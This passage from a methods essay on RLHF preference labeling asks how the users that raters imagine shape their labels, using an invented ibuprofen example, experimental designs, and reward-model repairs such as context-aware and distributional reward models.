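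These ratings do not show what human raters would do. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts. Their instructions also let o3 score a response one point lower than the other rules implied if the user was highly vulnerable, which could account for up to half of the two-point fall.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied the same rating scale to 15,555 real health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Each user's profile came from what that person had told ChatGPT in earlier conversations. Without the profiles, roughly a fifth to a quarter of conversations in each country were rated high-risk, and adding the profiles raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points. Using real users removes the doubt about invented ones, but the judge was again an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

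AI judges can also give context too little weight. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of them in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that explanations of unfamiliar slang improved their safety judgments. But the judges rarely changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they had learned in training. Nobody can therefore predict whether an AI judge will react more or less than a person to a given description.

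No study appears to have repeated *Safe for Whom?* with human judges. The nearest evidence from people is in *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), which found that context had a substantial effect on human judgments of safety (p < 0.0001). According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the researchers paired each of 450 harmful-looking queries with one context that made it safe and another that made it unsafe. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. So people do change their judgments when only the context changes. But the researchers designed the contexts to differ in safety, and participants judged queries one at a time instead of choosing between two responses. A description of an ordinary ibuprofen user could have a much smaller effect.

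### What else a description implies

Suppose raters choose B more often after reading that the user has kidney disease. They may be responding to the disease, but they may also have assumed that the user is elderly, takes other medicines and lives alone. Some may instead assume that the user is safe, reasoning that a doctor must already have warned them about ibuprofen.

Dafoe and colleagues call two versions of a scenario information equivalent if the difference between them affects only the belief the researcher wants to change. They found that this condition often fails. In 2015 they asked 3,080 Americans whether the United States should use force against an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some participants read that the country was a democracy, and others that it was not. The researchers also asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, because its present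 form of government could not have affected that.

In the basic version, the word "democracy" changed all ten of the background beliefs that were measured. Participants who read it were more likely to think that the country was rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. These assumptions are sensible because democracies are more likely than other countries to have those features. But a difference in support for force could then come from beliefs about alliances or religion rather than about democracy.

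The researchers tried three remedies:

- They told participants that the situation was general and not about a specific country. This made little difference, which suggests that asking raters to think of "a user in general" would not stop them from filling in details.
- They stated some of the background details, such as trade and alliances. This reduced differences in beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about religion or race.
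- They described an accident that decided the form of government. An officer shot the president, who either survived, leaving the democracy in place, or died, after which the army took over. This worked best, because the path of a bullet says little about a country's religion or wealth.

People were less willing to attack a democracy in all the versions. When information equivalence fails, the cause of an effect is uncertain, but the effect may still be real.

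In the ibuprofen comparison, the researcher can easily use an accident to vary the context. Every rater could read that the user lives in a town with one pharmacy, and half could also read that a power cut has closed it. Raters would then have little reason to think the two users differ in age or health. Inventing an accident that gives someone kidney disease without suggesting anything else about them is much harder, so the researcher would have to state the most important details about the user instead.

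The assumptions about age and medicines are a problem if the researcher wants to claim that kidney disease itself changes the label. They matter less if the claim is that raters choose differently when they picture a patient, because the assumptions are part of what raters picture. For example, a rater who imagines her elderly father during ordinary labeling also imagines his age and his other medicines.

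### Four versions of the ibuprofen comparison

The experiment below uses new raters from the same pool as the interviewed raters. The researcher assigns each rater to one version at random. The last column shows the share of raters expected to choose A if picturing a user affects the label as the interviews suggest.

| Version | What the rater learns about the user | Expected share for A |
|---|---|---|
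| No scenario | Nothing, as in normal labeling | 62.5% |
| Healthy adult | "The person who wrote this is 35, has no health conditions and has taken nothing for the cold yet." | 87.5% |
| Patient at risk | The same sentence, but with "has kidney disease" or "is seven months pregnant" in place of "has no health conditions" | 25% |
| Probed before labeling | Nothing, but the rater answers the probe about the user before choosing | 62.5% if the probe has no effect |

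The patient version has two forms because half of the patients in the invented interviews were pregnant and half had kidney disease. Half of the raters assigned to this version should read each form. Stating the user's age in every description keeps raters from assuming the patient is older. But if many interviewees pictured an elderly patient, a 35-year-old is a poor substitute. In that case, the researcher can also randomize the age, so that some healthy users and some patients with kidney disease are 70.

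Raters who read a description must also be told that the AI system saw only the prompt. Otherwise, a rater who has just read that the user is healthy may mark B down for asking a question whose answer is on the rater's screen. Kempermann and colleagues gave their AI judge a similar instruction. The two responses must be identical in every version, and any checklist should appear in every version or in none.

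After each rater records a label, the researcher should ask whom they had in mind, to see whether the description worked. The researcher should also ask them to estimate something that kidney disease would not have caused, such as the user's age (if the description doesn't give it) or whether the user lives alone. If the answers differ between the healthy and patient versions, the description has changed what raters imagine about the user beyond their health. Asking either question before the label is recorded could affect the rater's choice.

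Some raters will ignore the description. Suppose that 90% of raters in the patient version say they pictured a patient, compared with 10% in the healthy version, and that A's share of the labels is 50 points lower in the patient version. The descriptions changed whom about 80% of raters pictured, so the effect on those raters is roughly 0.50/0.80, or 62.5 points. Dafoe and colleagues explain that this correction is valid only if the description affects the label solely through the belief the researcher meant to change, so it fails if the description also changes other beliefs that matter. The correction also requires that no rater reacts in reverse, for instance by picturing a healthy adult only when told about a patient.

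A rater who reads about kidney disease may also guess that the researcher expects them to choose B. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experiments with more than 12,000 participants in total. Telling participants what the researchers hoped to find did not change the results. But professional raters may try harder than survey participants to give the expected answer, because someone may check their work. Showing each rater only one version of a comparison makes the purpose harder to guess.

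### The mixture check

If raters in normal labeling picture either a healthy adult or a patient, and a pictured user has the same effect as a described one, the no-scenario group should behave like a mixture of the other two. Let *w* be the share of raters who picture a healthy adult. Let $P_H$ and $P_R$ be the shares who choose A when the researcher describes a healthy adult and a patient at risk. The share who choose A without a scenario should then be

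$$P_0 = w P_H + (1-w) P_R$$

In the interviews, 60% of raters pictured a healthy adult, and 87.5% of those raters chose A. The other 40% pictured a patient, and 25% of them chose A. The overall share choosing A was therefore 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.625.

This result must equal the share of interviewed raters who chose A (25 of 40), because it counts the same people, split into two groups. If 62.5% of the new no-scenario group also choose A, that shows only that the new raters resemble the old ones. The real test is whether *w* from the interviews and $P_H$ and $P_R$ from the experiment together predict the new no-scenario group's choices. The table shows some possible results.

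| Healthy adult | Patient at risk | No scenario | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 25% | 62.5% | Raters pictured the users they reported, and this affected their labels |
| 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | Something other than the user determined the labels |
| 75% | 50% | 62.5% | The user explains part of the difference seen in the interviews |
| 87.5% | 25% | 80% | Fewer raters pictured a patient than the interviews suggested |
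| 87.5% | 25% | 30% | Many raters considered several users and chose the safer response |

In the top row, both descriptions have the effect the interviews suggested, and the mixture predicts the no-scenario share. This is strong evidence for the interview reports but not proof, because two errors could cancel out, for example if some raters invented a patient on request while others pictured one without mentioning it.

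The second row shows the expected result if nurses chose B because of their training rather than the patient they pictured. Random assignment puts about the same proportion of nurses in each group, so A gets 62.5% in every group. Raters who chose first and then described a suitable user would produce the same result. The mixture formula also predicts 62.5% here, whatever the value of *w*, so a match with the formula is informative only if the two descriptions lead to different labels.

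The third row shows how weak the check can be even when they do. Changing the described user changes A's share by 25 points, well short of the 62.5-point difference in the interviews, so most of that difference must have another source. But the mixture formula predicts 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 65%, which is almost impossible to distinguish from 62.5% in practice. The researcher should compare A's share under the two descriptions before checking the mixture.

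When the descriptions do change the labels but the prediction is wrong, the researcher can work backward to the share of raters who acted as if the user were healthy:

$$w = \frac{P_0 - P_R}{P_H - P_R}$$

In the fourth row, this is (0.80 − 0.25)/(0.875 − 0.25), or 88%, compared with the 60% who reported picturing a healthy adult. Some interviewees may have invented a patient when asked, and others may have pictured one only after reading response B, too late to affect their choice.

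In the bottom row, only 8% of raters acted as if the user were certainly healthy. The raters in that row might still have reported their thoughts accurately if they weighed several possible users but mentioned only the most likely one. The researcher could test this by telling another group that six in ten people who send this prompt are healthy and four in ten are at risk. If that group also mostly chooses B, raters are probably weighing several possible users.

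Raters who pictured nobody need a separate term in the prediction, because they aren't among the 40 in the invented study. Suppose a fifth of all raters pictured nobody, and 80% of that group chose A. The prediction becomes 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 66%. The group's 80% has to come from the interviews, since no description can make a rater picture nobody.

The formula also assumes that raters who picture a healthy adult would react to a patient the same way as raters who picture a patient unprompted. Nurses, for example, might react more strongly to kidney disease than other raters do. If the researcher has recorded which raters are nurses, they can run the check separately for each group.

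### How many raters the test needs

A small experiment can show whether the described user affects the label. If the true shares are 87.5% and 25%, ten raters per description would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting the smaller difference between 75% and 50% takes about 55 raters per description, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

The mixture check needs far more data. With 40 interviews, the estimate that 60% of raters pictured a healthy adult has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. That error alone means the predicted share for A could be anywhere from 53% to 72%. If the researcher instead estimates *w* from 400 web probes and assigns 400 raters to each version, the margin of error for the whole check is about six points. The check could then easily detect the 80% in the fourth row, but not the difference between 62.5% and 65%.

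A team of 40 raters cannot provide such numbers for a single comparison, but it can spread the experiment over many comparisons, with each rater seeing different versions of different comparisons. Forty raters who each label 30 comparisons provide 1,200 labels, or 300 per version. The analysis must account for the tendency of labels from the same rater or the same comparison to be alike. It would show whether descriptions generally change labels, but provide little evidence about the ibuprofen comparison. A rater who has read about several users may also start imagining users when a prompt has no description. Each rater should therefore label some comparisons without descriptions before seeing any, so that the researcher can check whether later labels given without descriptions look different.

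### Probing before the label

The fourth version tests whether thinking about the user changes which response raters choose. Raters read the prompt and both responses, answer the interview's probe about the user, and then choose. If 62.5% of the no-scenario group choose A but only 50% of this group do, the probe has probably made raters more cautious. Detecting a ten-point drop requires about 380 raters in each group.

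Such a fall would mean that raters normally think about the user less than they do when someone asks about the user. It would not discredit interviews in which the probe came after the label, because the probe could not have changed a label already recorded. But it would be a reason to distrust labels from later comparisons in the same interview, when raters expect the probe.

The descriptions from this group are also useful, because raters give them before recording a choice. If picturing a patient is as strongly associated with choosing B here as it was in the interviews, raters are less likely to have invented a user to defend a label. But they may still have made up their minds while reading, and a rater who has just described a pregnant woman may feel obliged to choose B to be consistent.

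To keep the responses from influencing the answers, the researcher can ask half of this group about the user after they have read only the prompt. Those raters can't invent a user to fit a response, but they also can't mention a user whom response B would have brought to mind. If raters who have read B often mention pregnancy and those who have read only the prompt hardly ever do, part of the scenario comes from the response.

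## Changing the labeling task or the reward model

Once a researcher knows whom raters pictured and whether it affected their labels, the developer can change what raters read, what they record, or how the reward model uses their labels. Some of these changes take an afternoon to write, while others multiply the number of labels the developer has to pay for.

### Rewriting the instructions

The easiest fix is a new rule that covers every comparison, such as "Assume that the user may have a health condition they have not mentioned." In *Disambiguating sentiment annotation*, Äyräväinen, Hinds and colleagues (2025) expected detailed rules to make labels more consistent. An earlier meta-analysis found that instructions and more intensive training improved agreement in several language-labeling tasks.

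Researchers at the University of Bath had crowdworkers label 252 deliberately ambiguous sentences as positive, negative, mixed or neutral. One group of 53 read three short paragraphs of instructions with two examples. Another 53 read a definition of sentiment, three examples of each label, and rules for nine kinds of sentence. Some of the sentences pose much the same problem as the ibuprofen prompt. Whether "England lost to France" is bad news depends on who is speaking, and raters couldn't tell that from the sentence. Raters with the detailed instructions were supposed to go by the wording, so "lost" made the sentence negative.

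| Result | Detailed instructions | Minimal instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Raters' own labels unchanged a week later | 77% | 80% |
| Majority label was the intended one, all sentences | 86% | 79% |
| Majority label was the intended one, sentences that depend on the speaker's side | 93% | 75% |
| Median time for the first session | 62 minutes | 41 minutes |

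Raters with detailed instructions agreed with one another significantly less, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They were also slightly less consistent with themselves, though that difference could be due to chance.

Agreement fell most for sentences with two opinions, such as "I liked the food, but the waiter was rude". The detailed rules allowed "mixed" only if neither feeling was stronger, which is a fine judgment. The other group had seen this sentence labeled "mixed" and could apply that label to every sentence like it. They agreed more, but their majority label was the intended one for only half of these sentences, compared with about two thirds in the detailed group. Some of their agreement therefore probably came from using the same shortcut.

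Many raters also didn't follow the rules closely. In the detailed group, 45% said they often checked the instructions and 45% said they did not. One rater remembered the rule about England and France but labeled similar sports results neutral because "these are factual statements not opinions". Other raters imagined saying the sentence themselves. Both groups complained that they had too little context, which a general rule cannot supply.

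These raters were crowdworkers judging single sentences, and professional raters who get regular feedback may follow rules better. Still, a developer should keep a new rule short and check whether it changes the labels in the intended direction, because agreement alone isn't evidence that it does. If the rule is to assume a patient at risk, response A's share should fall toward 25%, its share for that description in the invented experiment.

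Other teams' experience is hard to use as a guide. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 papers and found that authors often leave out how they trained raters and how well the raters agreed.

### Training raters to judge by a rule

A developer can also teach raters how to reach a judgment. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using a simple computer game in which a delivery vehicle gains and loses points. Participants compared pairs of short paths and could judge each path by the points it collected or by how close its moves came to the best possible ones. The two rules can lead to different choices, for instance when one path collects a coin and the other heads toward a distant goal worth far more.

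The researchers taught ten people to calculate each quantity and let them practice with feedback. Both groups then followed their rule more closely than ten untrained people. In a second experiment, participants learned a rule in one game and applied it in another. Those who learned to add up points still followed their rule more closely than untrained people, but those who learned to judge the quality of the moves did not. The group that judged moves also reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the harder calculation tired them.

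Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved nine people slightly toward adding up points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to encourage one rule shifted answers significantly toward another.

Labels that followed a rule more closely did not always produce a better reward model either. In the first training experiment, labels from people who had learned to add up points produced worse results than labels from untrained people.

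A developer could use similar training to teach raters to weigh all plausible users instead of choosing for the first one who comes to mind. The ibuprofen raters would all choose B if they considered a 60/40 mix of users. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues told participants exactly what each object in the game was worth, but a preference rater has to estimate how likely each user is and how much a response would help or harm them. The training would therefore have to supply at least the likelihoods.

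### Stating one scenario

A more direct fix is to describe the user in each comparison. Someone has to write these descriptions, or check an AI model's drafts, for what may be tens of thousands of prompts.

This can make the labels look much better than they are. In the invented experiment, 62.5% of raters chose A without a description, and 87.5% chose it after reading about a healthy adult. The chance that two random raters agree rises from 53% to 78%, and A's lead in the reward model grows from 0.51 to 1.95. A developer who measured success by agreement would think the problem was solved, even though the data no longer represent the patients.

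The reward model must also receive the description. If the developer removes it before training, it becomes hidden context, and the model learns that A is better for everyone who asks about ibuprofen. Keeping it lets the model learn what healthy adults need, though the model still has to extrapolate to everyone else.

Giving raters one scenario therefore suits a system with a narrow audience, such as a reference tool for hospital pharmacists. For a general chatbot, it mostly replaces the raters' guesses about the user with the developer's.

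### Several scenarios, weighted by real users

To cover more users, the developer can collect labels for the same comparison under several descriptions. Pitis and colleagues combine scores for different contexts into an average:

$$r(x,A) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, r(x,z,A)$$

Here *r(x, z, A)* is the score of response *A* for prompt *x* in scenario *z*, and *p(z | x)* is the share of people sending prompt *x* who are in scenario *z*.

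Health surveys can show how common kidney disease or pregnancy is among adults, but the people who ask about ibuprofen are not a random sample of adults. Suppose that 2% of adults are at risk and that they are three times as likely as others to send this prompt. Their share of the people asking is then

$$\frac{0.02 \times 3}{0.02 \times 3 + 0.98 \times 1} \approx 5.8\%$$

With the values used earlier, B is the better response when more than 1 user in 30 (3.3%) is at risk. A would be better at the general population rate of 2%, but B is better at the corrected rate.

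A developer could estimate how much more likely some people are to ask by looking for conversations in which users later mention a health condition. Asking a random sample of users an optional question, "Who is this for?", would be more direct. Both estimates would be skewed if people with a condition are more willing to mention it, and both methods need strict privacy protection because they involve health information.

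Correct weights are still not enough, because the scores leave out how much harm a response would do. In the invented experiment, A leads by 1.95 for the healthy adult and trails by 1.10 for the patient, so A has the higher weighted average score until 64% of users are patients.

The developer therefore also needs to know the stakes. Raters could score how each response would leave the user, on a scale with fixed examples such as "loses a minute" and "needs hospital treatment". Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical ratings by ordinary least squares learns the average value of a response, even with hidden context. This assumes that raters report values on a common scale, which is a strong assumption because people use rating scales differently.

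The number of labels grows with the number of scenarios, so this fix makes sense only for prompts where an experiment has shown that the user matters. Pitis and colleagues are more optimistic about how many labels are needed, because they suspect that a prompt has fewer relevant contexts than possible responses.

### Letting raters record what they assumed

The developer can ask raters to record whom they pictured instead of telling them whom to picture. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, propose something similar for tasks such as detecting hate speech. They point out that two people can give a text the same label while relying on different parts of the guidelines. In their method, raters record only which guideline definitions apply to the text, and a fixed table then converts these into labels. If the developer later changes the categories, nobody has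 to relabel the texts.

After choosing a response, raters could tick "healthy adult", "patient at risk", "no one in particular" or "other" to show whom they had pictured. The developer could later weight the labels from each group differently without buying new ones. This would be cheaper than labeling every comparison under several descriptions, but less reliable. If most raters who tick "patient at risk" are nurses, the weights would reflect nurses' tastes as well as patients' needs. Raters will also start picturing someone once they know the boxes are coming, so a developer who wants to track what raters normally imagine should show the boxes only occasionally.

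Raters could also have a button that reads "It depends on the user". Saravanan and colleagues offer a rule for using such answers together with repeated labels. If many raters decline to choose either response, the developer should seek more information. If few decline but raters stick to opposite choices, the developer should consider different responses for different people. If neither happens, the developer can treat the disagreement as noise.

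In simulations, this rule worked reliably only when the researchers had both repeated labels and the option to decline. They also used 512 ordinary labels per comparison, about a hundred times as many as developers usually collect, so in practice developers would have to apply the rule to groups of similar comparisons.

The rule also groups ties, refusals and responses that raters cannot compare into one category. To study which users raters imagine, a tie has to be a separate option. A rater who finds two answers about ibuprofen equally good for everyone doesn't need to know more about the user, but a rater who would choose differently for a pregnant woman does. Even if few raters press the button, the user may still matter, because raters who assumed the user was a healthy adult would see no reason to press it.

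### Reward models that receive the context

Describing the user to raters is wasted effort if the reward model ignores the description. To test whether reward models use such context, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 paired items. The items in each pair have the same prompt and two responses, but their contexts differ in a way that reverses which response is better. A model that ignores the context can therefore do no better than chance.

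In one pair of scenarios, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better response covers vitamins and the history of the dish if the essay is for a nutrition class, and sales if it is for a business competition. Each context comes in two versions, a one-sentence criterion and a longer description of the situation. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, generated all of the data, and people who checked 100 items agreed with at least 95% of the preferences.

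The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on items like these and some general preference data. The table shows how often models chose the correct response in new items.

| Model | With a one-sentence criterion | With a description of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model before the extra training | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters) | 92.5% | 81.1% |
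| Context-aware reward model | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Without any context, every model scored about 50%. The context-aware model had the advantage of training on the same kind of item. On another dataset, where the context was a set of instructions to the AI system, its accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.7% after the extra training. Models still sometimes ignored the context. When the researchers asked the context-aware model to prefer bad responses, it still chose the response that people had originally preferred in 52% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on AI responses. Current models may follow such instructions better than these models from 2024 and earlier.

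Another test with Chatbot Arena data suggests that finding the right context is harder than using it. When GPT-4 guessed the context from the prompt and responses alone, the context-aware model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. It rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which response the person had chosen, but that figure is inflated because a context inferred from the choice can reveal the choice. Interviews could get the context from the rater, though descriptions given after the choice may also reveal the choice.

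A system might also learn about a user over time. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the test items as five invented people would, then infer each person's profile from some of their choices. The reward model predicted 53% of preferences without a profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the real profile. But a stable profile won't show that a healthy user is asking about ibuprofen for her father this time.

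The researchers acknowledge that their data is synthetic, mostly in English and limited to single exchanges. They call for datasets in which people supply the contexts. A labeling team could produce such a dataset by recording its raters' assumptions.

### Reward models that output a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues take a different approach, which they call distributional preference learning. It works with ordinary labels and needs no record of the context. Instead of one score, the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the range is a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the predicted chance that raters prefer A is

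$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Wide spreads push the prediction toward 50%. In the other version, the model assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of scores, so the range can have any shape.

To measure how much hidden context affects a dataset, they calculate the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between responses:

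$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of average scores}}{\text{variance of average scores}+\text{average variance within a response}}$$

They used data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness.

| Training data | Bell-curve version | Fixed-score version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness labels only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, without marking which is which | 0.53 | 0.41 |

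In the bell-curve version, the responses left 11% and 23% of the variation unexplained for the separate datasets and 47% for the mixture. The two versions give quite different figures for the same data, so an $r^2$ of 0.53 means little on its own. A developer should compare datasets using the same kind of model.

A wide spread shows that labels conflict in a way the prompt and response don't explain. It doesn't show why, because the model has no other information and differences in imagined users can produce the same labels as differences in taste. Siththaranjan and colleagues advise developers to examine responses with wide spreads by hand, and interviewing raters would be one way to do so.

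The spread can also make a system more cautious. When the researchers scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range instead of the average, the fixed-score version favored the harmful answer on 13.4% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, down from 32.1%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons did not fall.

The same rule could be too cautious for ibuprofen. If 2% of users are at risk and the model has learned what each response is worth to them, the bottom 1% of A's range reflects the harm to a patient. The rule therefore picks B, even though A is worth more to these users on average (0.88 versus 0.8).

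### Newer models of disagreement

In the bell-curve version, multiplying every average and every standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine how wide a spread is. To address this, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds two yes-or-no labels per response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good.

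Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1, and a response has an 80% chance of passing the first and a 30% chance of passing the second. Only one bell curve fits both figures, and it has an average of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.73. The method improved results on four datasets with split votes, but the additional labels came from other reward models and AI judges instead of human raters.

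A bell curve also has only one peak, but the ibuprofen raters value A at either 1 or −5, with nobody near the average of −1.4. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can represent such a split. The model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a score. Repeating this 32 times gives a set of scores that may form several clusters.

They compared these scores with repeated human ratings of helpfulness from HelpSteer2. The model's scores fell into separate clusters for 55.5% of responses on which raters differed by at least two points, and for 63.2% of those that received both low and high ratings. But this also happened for 37.6% of responses on which raters nearly agreed. Separate clusters are therefore a hint that raters disagree, but they can't replace asking several raters.

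*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a model that infers a new person's preferences from a few of their labels. It attributes differences in labels to the labeler. If a nurse always pictures patients while labeling, such a model would probably learn that she likes caution, and a system personalized for her would stay cautious when she asks about her own cold.

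No published test appears to have compared any of these models with a record of the users raters pictured. A researcher with such a record could check whether the responses with two clusters of scores are the ones for which raters described two kinds of user.

### Choosing a repair

The table matches the possible findings to repairs. The matches are inferences from the evidence above, and nobody has tested them as a set.

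| What the interviews and experiment found | What to change | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all raters pictured one kind of user | Nothing, if most real users are like that; otherwise describe more realistic users | Raters can agree and all be wrong about who asks |
| Raters pictured several kinds of user, and describing the user changed their labels | Collect labels for each kind of user and give the descriptions to the reward model, or train the system to ask | The developer needs the real mix of users and the stakes for each |
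| Raters pictured several kinds of user, but describing the user changed nothing | Handle the disagreement as a difference in taste or standards | More detail about the user would be wasted |
| Raters pictured nobody | Nothing, if one response is better for every plausible user; otherwise add an "it depends on the user" option | The new option may itself make raters picture someone |
| Raters invented a user when asked | Nothing yet; use their descriptions in an experiment | A vivid description is not evidence that it affected the label |

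Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers exclude labels, or give them less weight, when the rater had no real preference. But a rater who pictured nobody and chose A because "it just answered the question" may still have had a firm preference. If that rater makes the same choice again later, the developer has little reason to discard the label.

### When the system should ask

Most of these repairs help a developer choose one response for everyone who sends the same short prompt. If that response is A, it harms some patients no matter how carefully the developer weighted the labels. A clarifying question avoids this problem because the user usually knows whether she is pregnant, so the system doesn't have to rely on an estimate of how many users are pregnant.

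Asking the user a question is worth the delay if the answer would change the response, the user is likely to know the answer, and a mistake would do much more harm than the wait. The ibuprofen prompt meets these conditions fairly well, although someone with undiagnosed kidney disease would give the wrong answer. A request for a gift idea may meet the first two, but a poor suggestion does little harm. If the exceptions fit in one sentence, the system can instead answer at once and state who should not take the drug. This is harder when the right advice depends on several facts about the user.

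In an ordinary comparison of A and B, raters see the delay that B causes but not the better advice that follows, so they may undervalue clarifying questions. The developer could instead show them the whole exchange, once with a healthy adult who replies "neither" and gets the usual dose, and once with a woman who says she is seven months pregnant and is told to avoid ibuprofen.
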